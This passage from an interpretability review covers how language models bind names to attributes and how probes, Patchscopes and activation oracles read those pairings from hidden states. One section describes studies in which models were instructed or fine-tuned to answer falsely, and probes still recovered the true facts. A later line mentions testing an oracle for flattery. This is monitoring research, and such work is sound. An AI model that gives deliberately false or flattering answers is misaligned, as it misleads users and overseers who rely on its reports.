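These results agree with the experiments on binding IDs, where models answered from the states at the entity and attribute even if later states also held copies. The results don't show whether the copy could serve as a backup, as the copied answers do in Gandikota and colleagues' vision-language model. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to Alice's sentence and then asking the model who is tall.

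### Two pairings on one word

The prior-entity slot holds information about a second character, but the model can't use it to answer simple questions about that character. The researchers therefore looked for sentences that would require a model to attach two usable pairings to one token, and came up with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

The word "food" is the first point at which the model can determine what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Because attention is one-way, the model cannot store either fact at the earlier names or verbs. To finish a sentence such as "Alice is the one who consumes", the model must keep all four pairings distinct.

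The researchers wrote 400 such prompts and required an immediate answer, without any written reasoning. They also tested two easier versions:

- In the separated version, each fact has its own sentence, such as "Alice prepares food."
- In the flipped version, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". The model can then store one pairing at each name.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on the original sentences. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent mistakes. A score of up to 75% doesn't indicate success here, because a model that attached only the nearest pairing to each object, such as "Bob consumes food", would get half the questions right and could guess half of the rest correctly.

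Most models were nearly perfect on the separated version and did much better on the flipped one than on the original. The number of facts alone therefore doesn't explain the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models at the time, handled even the original sentences well. Within each family, the stronger model always did better.

The researchers give three possible explanations for how the newer models manage this:

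- The model may compress each person and verb into one vector, such as "Alice-prepares", and store both vectors at "food".
- It may use slots at "food", with "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another. Sharing a slot would show which person goes with which verb.
- It may avoid the problem by spreading the pairings over neighbouring tokens, for example one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

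Deciding between these explanations would require access to the models' hidden states, but both models are closed. If the third explanation is right, a probe at "food" would find only one of the two pairings, even though the model has information about both.

The test also has a weakness as evidence about single tokens. Sentences that put a shared object at the end are less common than either of the easier versions, so some models may have parsed the grammar incorrectly. The flipped version also has two people and one object, but its word order is more common. Models that write out their reasoning can often avoid the difficulty by first restating the sentence as separate facts.

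### Other gaps between decoding and use

Researchers have found this kind of gap in other settings. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear directions capture which broader category a concept belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, the directions often recovered the category reasonably well but had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, they did fairly well on both tests. Models may therefore differ in whether they use information that can be decoded from them.

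One way to check whether a model uses information is to remove it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the directions that encode a feature, removed those directions and measured how much the model's performance changed. Tang and colleagues used the same approach to find that the model apparently ignores the removal information at the box number.

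In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked for the right answer in runs where the model gave a wrong one. Their prompts assign a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, with hundreds of tokens of filler after each assignment. Models asked for the first key's word often answer with the second key's word, which appeared more recently.

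When Qwen2.5-3B made such errors, a probe on the final-layer state at the last token recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for a random guess. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded the answer but failed to use it.

That conclusion goes further than the probe supports. The probe's training data contained only errors, where the correct word was always the first of the two and never the one the model gave. The probe could therefore succeed by finding the first word mentioned, or whichever mentioned word the model was not about to output. Neither strategy requires the state to link "apple" with the first key. The 2% baseline is also too low, because it assumes a guess among all the possible words. Guessing between the two words in the prompt would be right half the time.

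A test with 1,024 tokens of filler is more informative about the cause of the errors. Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment at intervals near the question. The model could evidently handle the question, so it had trouble retrieving the pairing from far back in the text.

### Whose trait a probe has found

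In Karim and colleagues' experiment, finding the right word doesn't establish which key it belongs to. The slots create the same problem when the entities are people. For example, someone who examines the full stop after "Bob is cool" might find "tall", which is in the list but describes Alice. A trait found there could also belong to Zed, since the first character remains readable at later tokens.

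The risk depends on the probe's training. A probe trained to read the current character's trait, using many lists with randomly assigned traits, should mostly ignore the copy. A probe trained to detect whether a text has mentioned a tall character may read either slot. A probe trained at Bob's tokens to predict Alice's trait can be highly accurate, even though the model uses Alice's own tokens to answer who is tall.

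Automatic methods for labeling directions can fail in a similar way. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break hidden states down into many features, and researchers often name a feature by looking at the words where it is most active. A feature for "the previous character is tall" would be most active in descriptions of characters introduced just after a tall one. A researcher who read only those descriptions would look for a trait the characters share, and might find none or settle on the wrong one.

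## Reading the pairing out of hidden states

To recover a pairing, a method has to identify both the attribute and the entity it belongs to. A probe that finds "tall" in the hidden state at a full stop, for example, doesn't show who is tall. Propositional probes get the entity from its own token, by comparing two hidden states. Methods that describe a hidden state in words often read only one position, so they can name the right entity only if that state identifies it or if they guess correctly.

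### Matching attributes to names

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) turned hidden states into statements such as LivesIn(Bob, Thailand). They worked mainly with Tulu-2-13B, which has 40 layers. Each passage describes two people and gives each a country, a food and an occupation, so a complete readout has six statements.

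The method first looks for words. There is one linear probe for each category, such as names or countries. It reads the layer 20 state $Z$ at every token and returns either a value from a fixed list or nothing:

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i \, u_i \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i \, u_i \cdot Z > h \\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The direction $u_i$ for a value is the average state for that value minus the average over all values, and $h$ is a threshold. Feng and colleagues estimated that the states contributing most to the model's answers are mostly at the word itself, in the middle layers. For foods, which take two tokens, the second token matters most.

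The method then matches the words. In the passage about Alice and Bob, it would work like this:

1. The name probe finds "Alice" and "Bob".
2. The country probe finds "France" and "Thailand".
3. A similarity score compares the state at "Thailand" with the state at each name. If the score is higher for "Bob", the method returns LivesIn(Bob, Thailand).
4. The same comparison assigns "France" to a name.

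The relation "lives in" comes from the category, because countries have only one relation to people in these passages. The method couldn't distinguish where Bob lives from where he was born, whereas the cell-based readout of Dai and colleagues includes an index for the relation. The published lists cover only 60 names and 16 countries. They include neither Bob nor Thailand, so this example would need new directions for both.

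### Finding the binding subspace

The similarity score compares the two states only within a subspace of 50 directions:

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions, and the diagonal matrix $S$ weights them. Feng and colleagues found the directions by erasing the binding and looking for changes that restore it. A matrix fitted to labelled pairs would have captured only the binding IDs that occur in the training passages.

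They started with the ID differences $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_A$ from Feng and Steinhardt's earlier experiments. Adding half a difference to the first name and subtracting half from the second gives both names the same ID, midway between the original two. After the same change to the countries, the model can only guess who lives where. They then added a further vector $x$ to the names and $y$ to the countries, with opposite signs for the two people:

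$$Z_{E_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_E + x, \qquad Z_{E_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_E - x$$

$$Z_{A_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A + y, \qquad Z_{A_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A - y$$

Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the right country when the question asks about each person in turn. Without any further change, $F(0,0)$ is about 0.5. Changing only the names can't help, because the countries still share an ID. The probability rises only if $x$ and $y$ match, and the mixed second derivative measures this joint effect:

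$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y), \qquad H = U S V^\top$$

The second equation is a singular value decomposition, which ranks the pairs of matching directions by strength. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50.

Swapping two names' states within this subspace switched the countries the model linked to them. This also worked with the third person in a passage, although the subspace came from passages with two people. Another subspace, trained directly to make such swaps succeed in passages with two people, failed to swap the second and third people.

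The similarity score worked less well with three people, because it did not clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 directions have nothing to do with binding. These would do no harm in a swap but would add noise to a comparison.

The score compares both tokens at layer 15 because Feng and colleagues suspect that their ID vectors are still alike there. The model seems to read the ID at "Bob" around layer 15 but the one at "Thailand" around layer 30, and by then the two vectors differ.

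### How accurate the readout is

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences. They tested them on similar sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the probes with asking the model about each fact. Overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the readout and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either:

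| Text | All six right, asking | All six right, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Much of the loss on stories comes from finding the words rather than matching them. Each of the four word probes found the correct set of values in 85 to 99% of the English stories. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 68% of stories, so the matching step would account for a smaller loss.

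When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on templates was still 0.33. A method that finds every word but matches only half of them correctly gets this score, because it returns three of the six correct statements along with three wrong ones. So the probes' 0.90 on stories is well above what finding the words alone would give.

Word order is a harder test. The probes handled long descriptions between a name and its country, sentences like "Germany is where Bob lives", and passages that name both people and then give the country of "the former" before that of "the latter". When "the latter" came first, they got both pairings right in only 44% of passages. Matching at random would give 25%, and matching the first name with the first country would give 0%. The subspace therefore seems to reflect both the order of mention and the actual pairing.

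In 78% of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring one country per person raised accuracy to 76%. This rule helps in an experiment where everyone has exactly one country, but it could cause errors in ordinary text, where two people may live in the same place.

### When the model's answer is biased or manipulated

The probes are most useful when the model's answers are unreliable. In one test, Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template passages. Asking the model then recovered all six facts in 7% of cases, while the probes recovered them in 98%.

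The model may have been following the instruction, so this doesn't show that it was mistaken about the passage. Because the instruction came first, it could have changed every hidden state in the passage, but the high score shows that it left the information about the pairings largely intact.

They also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The overlap from asking the model fell to 0.00, while the probes still reached 0.68, down from 0.78 before fine-tuning. But the probes got all six statements right only 9% of the time, so the fine-tuning did affect the readout.

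Dai and colleagues later used the gender-stereotype test to compare their entity index with these probes. Feng and colleagues reversed the last two sentences in half of the passages so that matching by order would not always work. The probes did worse on the reversed passages. They were also less accurate on passages that contradicted a stereotype than on ones that fit it, but there they still did better than asking the model. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model binds the facts and how it answers.

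### What Patchscopes tested

Propositional probes need a list of possible values. An inspection prompt avoids this by letting a model describe the state in its own words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues set out the procedure for Patchscopes in four steps:

1. Run the model on a passage and record the hidden state at one token after one layer.
2. Transform the state if necessary, for example to fit a different model.
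3. Run a model on the inspection prompt, such as "The largest city in X", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the state at X with the recorded one, then let the model finish its computation and write a continuation.

The attribute tests use the hidden state at the last token of a subject, such as "States" in "United States", taken from Wikipedia sentences that mention the subject. The correct answer for its largest city is New York City, whether or not the sentence mentions that city. The tests include only facts that GPT-J could complete from an ordinary prompt, so the model had learned them in training. The tests therefore don't show whether a hidden state holds a pairing that only the passage provides.

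On these facts, Patchscopes did significantly better than a trained linear probe in six of twelve tasks. For the currency of a country, Patchscopes scored 51% and the probe 18%. The scoring favoured Patchscopes, though, because an answer counted if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of the layer where the hidden state was inserted, and someone who doesn't know the right answer can't choose the layer that way.

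Another experiment did find information from earlier words in a later token's hidden state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inspected the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The text produced from its states described Wales for the first three layers, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself for layer 6. But the model had learned this name in training, so the result doesn't show that the same would happen with "Bob" and "Thailand".

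### Later methods and the positions they read

SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also inserts a hidden state into a prompt without training the model that describes it. Most later methods add training. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended an approach called LatentQA and trained models to answer arbitrary questions about hidden states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe a hidden state and another to reconstruct the state from the description.

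| Method | Hidden states it reads | What the tests ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One position | Facts from training, descriptions of entities |
| LatentQA | A system prompt, a user's message, or a message and the reply | The assistant's instructions and persona |
| Activation oracles | One position or several | Hidden words, facts from fine-tuning, text categories |
| Entity Lens | Last token of a name | The name itself |
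| Natural language autoencoders | One position, with later versions adding others | Hidden words, signs of fabrication, features of a text |

None of these tests requires identifying which of two people in a passage has which attribute. Karvonen and colleagues came closest, using 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. But they had fine-tuned the model on these facts, and each test prompt contained only one person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained version. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

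Even a name can be hard to recover from one hidden state. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) introduced the Entity Lens, which learns a single vector that prompts a model to reproduce a name from the state at the name's last token. With Phi-2, it reproduced 64% of names exactly from the state alone and 93% when the model could also see the original text. Without the text, it reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the states seem to represent names differently from random sequences.

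The higher score with the text is weaker evidence of what a state contains, because the model can copy the name from the passage and needs the state only to help find the right place.

Reading several positions can improve an oracle's answers, but it has a similar drawback. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. The oracle's average score was 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the final token's state and 2.10 when it read the states of the last 50 tokens. For binding, 50 tokens could include both "Bob" and "Thailand". An oracle that reads both words can match them itself, so a correct answer doesn't show where the original model held the link.

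Averaging several positions can even remove the link. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained one version of the method on averages of up to 256 neighbouring states, to make long texts cheaper to inspect. According to the binding ID formulas, the average of the four states in the running example is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[f_E(\text{Alice}) + f_A(\text{France}) + f_E(\text{Bob}) + f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_E(0) + b_A(0) + b_E(1) + b_A(1)\right]$$

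If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the sum would contain the same eight terms. An average of these states would contain both names and both countries but not show who lives where. Real states also hold other information, and Bazzani and Mossing scale them to equal length before averaging, so some trace of the pairing might survive. They also built a version that reads one position in many layers and adds a learned mixture of earlier positions. That mixture might preserve more of the pairing but, like the average, makes it harder to tell which token held the link.

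### Words without their roles

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on whether a pairing can be put into words. They studied who did what to whom, such as whether a doctor treated a nurse or the reverse. They split each hidden state into a "workspace", built from 16 directions that correspond to words, and a remainder. Then they trained probes to tell whether an entity was acting or being acted upon.

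In three Qwen and Gemma models, the probes were right 98 to 99% of the time when they read the full state at the last token of the sentence. They were right 95 to 98% of the time when they read the state without its workspace part, but only 57 to 59% of the time when they read the workspace part alone. A random subspace of the same size gave slightly better results than the workspace part, and guessing would give 50%. A method that only lists the words most active in a state could therefore return "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" without showing who treated whom.

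The near-perfect scores are for word pairs that the probes had seen in training. On new pairs, the probes at the last token did worse than chance, even with the full state, and those at the entity's own token were right about 59 to 64% of the time. So the probes may have learned patterns specific to doctors and nurses rather than a general mark for who is acting.

The workspace sometimes matters for binding too. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing its ten most active directions at the entity's token reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions caused almost no specific damage. Trained describers can also use the whole state, so they may recover roles that a list of active words leaves out.

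### Four states from one passage

Suppose the passage about Alice and Bob ends with the question "Which city does Bob live in?" and the beginning of an answer, "Bob lives in the city of". Someone could insert four of its hidden states, one at a time, into an inspection prompt. None of the studies above ran this series, so most of the expected results are predictions:

| Inserted state | Expected description | Basis |
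|---|---|---|
| First "Bob" | Bob, perhaps with France; Thailand only by guessing | One-way attention rules out Thailand; the rest is a prediction |
| "Thailand" | Thailand or Bangkok; Bob only sometimes | Similar tests support the country; the name is a prediction |
| Full stop after "Thailand" | Thailand, perhaps France; the link to Bob is unreliable | Prediction from probes |
| Last token, middle layers | No useful answer, or an item from the inspection prompt | Prediction from swaps |
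| Last token, late layers | Bangkok | Prediction from swaps |

For the hidden state at the first "Bob", the prompt "X lives in the country of" will still produce some country. It may well be France, because the state could contain information from the first sentence.

At "Thailand", the model should describe the country well, since the word is familiar and a single state was enough for many facts about countries in GPT-J. Whether it will also name Bob is harder to predict. The swaps in *Mixing Mechanisms* suggest that the later item in a pair holds information that identifies its partner. But attention heads only have to match this information with "Bob" in a question, so the model may not be able to turn it into the word "Bob".

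*Slot Machines* found that probes could read the traits of both the current and the previous character from the hidden state at the full stop. A description of that state might therefore mention both Thailand and France. The describing model would need to distinguish the current-entity slot from the prior-entity slot, and also recover the name, to say which country is Bob's. An untrained inspection prompt has a further problem, because the state at a full stop is partly a prediction of how the next sentence begins.

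At the last token, the result should depend on the layer. In the lookback experiments, this state held a pointer in the middle layers and the answer itself only later. The swaps in *Mixing Mechanisms* produced a word missing from the receiving passage only once the copied state held the finished answer. An inspection prompt doesn't contain "Bangkok" either, so this state should yield the word only in the later layers. "Bangkok" would be good evidence about what the model is going to say, but not that the passage supports it. If a bias led the model to answer "Paris", this state would presumably yield "Paris" too.

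### A binding ID without its partner

If the hidden state at "Thailand" holds only its content and an ID, an inspection prompt may contain nothing that matches the ID. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model links "Thailand" to "Bob" by matching their IDs. In the prompt "The person who lives in X is", the model can still read "Thailand" from X, but no other state has a matching ID, so the model will complete the sentence with whatever name or description is likely.

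An inserted state's ID might also match an unrelated example in the inspection prompt. Patchscopes prompts often begin with a few examples, such as three subjects with their descriptions, and the model presumably gives these their own ordering IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found that IDs from one task often work in another, so an inserted state marked "second" could draw the model towards the second example, much as a swapped pointer produced "beer" in the stories about drinks. No one seems to have tested this in an inspection prompt.

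A prompt that supplies the names could test this, such as "Alice and Bob are two people. The one who lives in X is". If the inserted state carries only an ordering ID, the model should choose the second name, so reversing the names should change the answer from Bob to Alice. If the state identifies Bob, the answer should be Bob in either order.

Alternatively, someone could insert the states at both "Bob" and "Thailand" into an activation oracle and ask whether they belong together. The oracle would then have both states to compare, as propositional probes do. But it might not have learned to compare IDs, since its training tasks didn't require that. It might also pair states just because they are next to each other, so the order of the inserted states should vary.

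### How a describing model can guess

A description can name the right person even if the inserted state doesn't identify that person. With only two people in the passage, a random guess is right half the time. If the passage says that Pierre lives in France, the state at "France" might also lead a model to write "Pierre" because the name is common there.

Training doesn't remove this problem. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often answer even when they have little evidence, because they never learned to express uncertainty. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that as natural language autoencoders are trained longer, their descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also contain more unsupported details. So a detailed sentence about Bob in Thailand isn't necessarily more reliable than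 a vague one.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding 50 training steps in which another model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward could also create a problem for studies of binding, because a describer can earn it by inferring what the text probably said, even if the original model hadn't linked the two words.

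### Controls for a readout

The most useful control changes the pairing while keeping the words the same. These three passages lead to different results at "Thailand", depending on what the readout picks up:

| Passage | If it recovers the name | If it recovers only the order | If it guesses from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in France, then Bob in Thailand | Bob | Second | Same name each time |
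| Bob in France, then Alice in Thailand | Alice | Second | Same name each time |
| Bob in Thailand, then Alice in France | Bob | First | Same name each time |

A describing model that reconstructs the words of the passage would also pass this test. Sentences with "the former" and "the latter" make that harder because the name is no longer next to "Thailand", so the model would also have to recover the names and their order. Propositional probes did poorly when "the latter" came first, so papers on new methods should report results for that order separately.

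Passages that give entities unlikely attributes help test whether a method's accuracy comes from general knowledge instead of the hidden state. For example, half of the passages should place Pierre in Peru and half in France. If the method is much more accurate on the France passages, its overall accuracy overstates how much it reads from the state. Random pairings are a good start, but pairings chosen to contradict a stereotype show the size of this effect more clearly.

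Reading neighbouring positions provides a check that needs no extra passages. The hidden state at "of", just before "Thailand", can't contain the country, so a method that returns Thailand there must be guessing. Reading the full stop and the first word of the next sentence is also useful. If these work as well as "Thailand", the information is available at several tokens, and a successful readout at one of them doesn't show that the pairing is held only there.

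To measure how much the describing model can do with the question alone, one baseline should give it the same prompt but replace the hidden state with an uninformative vector, such as one from an unrelated passage. A second baseline should give it the full text. Bauer and colleagues found that in the backtracking task, their oracle did better than this text baseline only when it could read a long enough stretch of states. For simple facts like Bob's country, the text baseline will usually be close to perfect, so it is mainly useful for passages where the model answers wrongly.

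Scoring an oracle only by its answers can also hide information. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. On a test for flattery, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, which is chance. But comparing the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case fairly well, at 0.83 where 0.5 is chance. For the question "Does Bob live in Thailand?", it is therefore better to compare these scores between passages where the answer is yes and passages where it is no.

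Repeating a question and keeping only consistent answers can remove some random guesses. In a task with hidden words, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers per case and kept the cases where at least eight agreed. These made up 19.4% of the total, and their answers were right 94.3% of the time. But this filter can't catch a guess that the describing model makes every time, such as placing Pierre in France, so it doesn't replace the swapped pairings.
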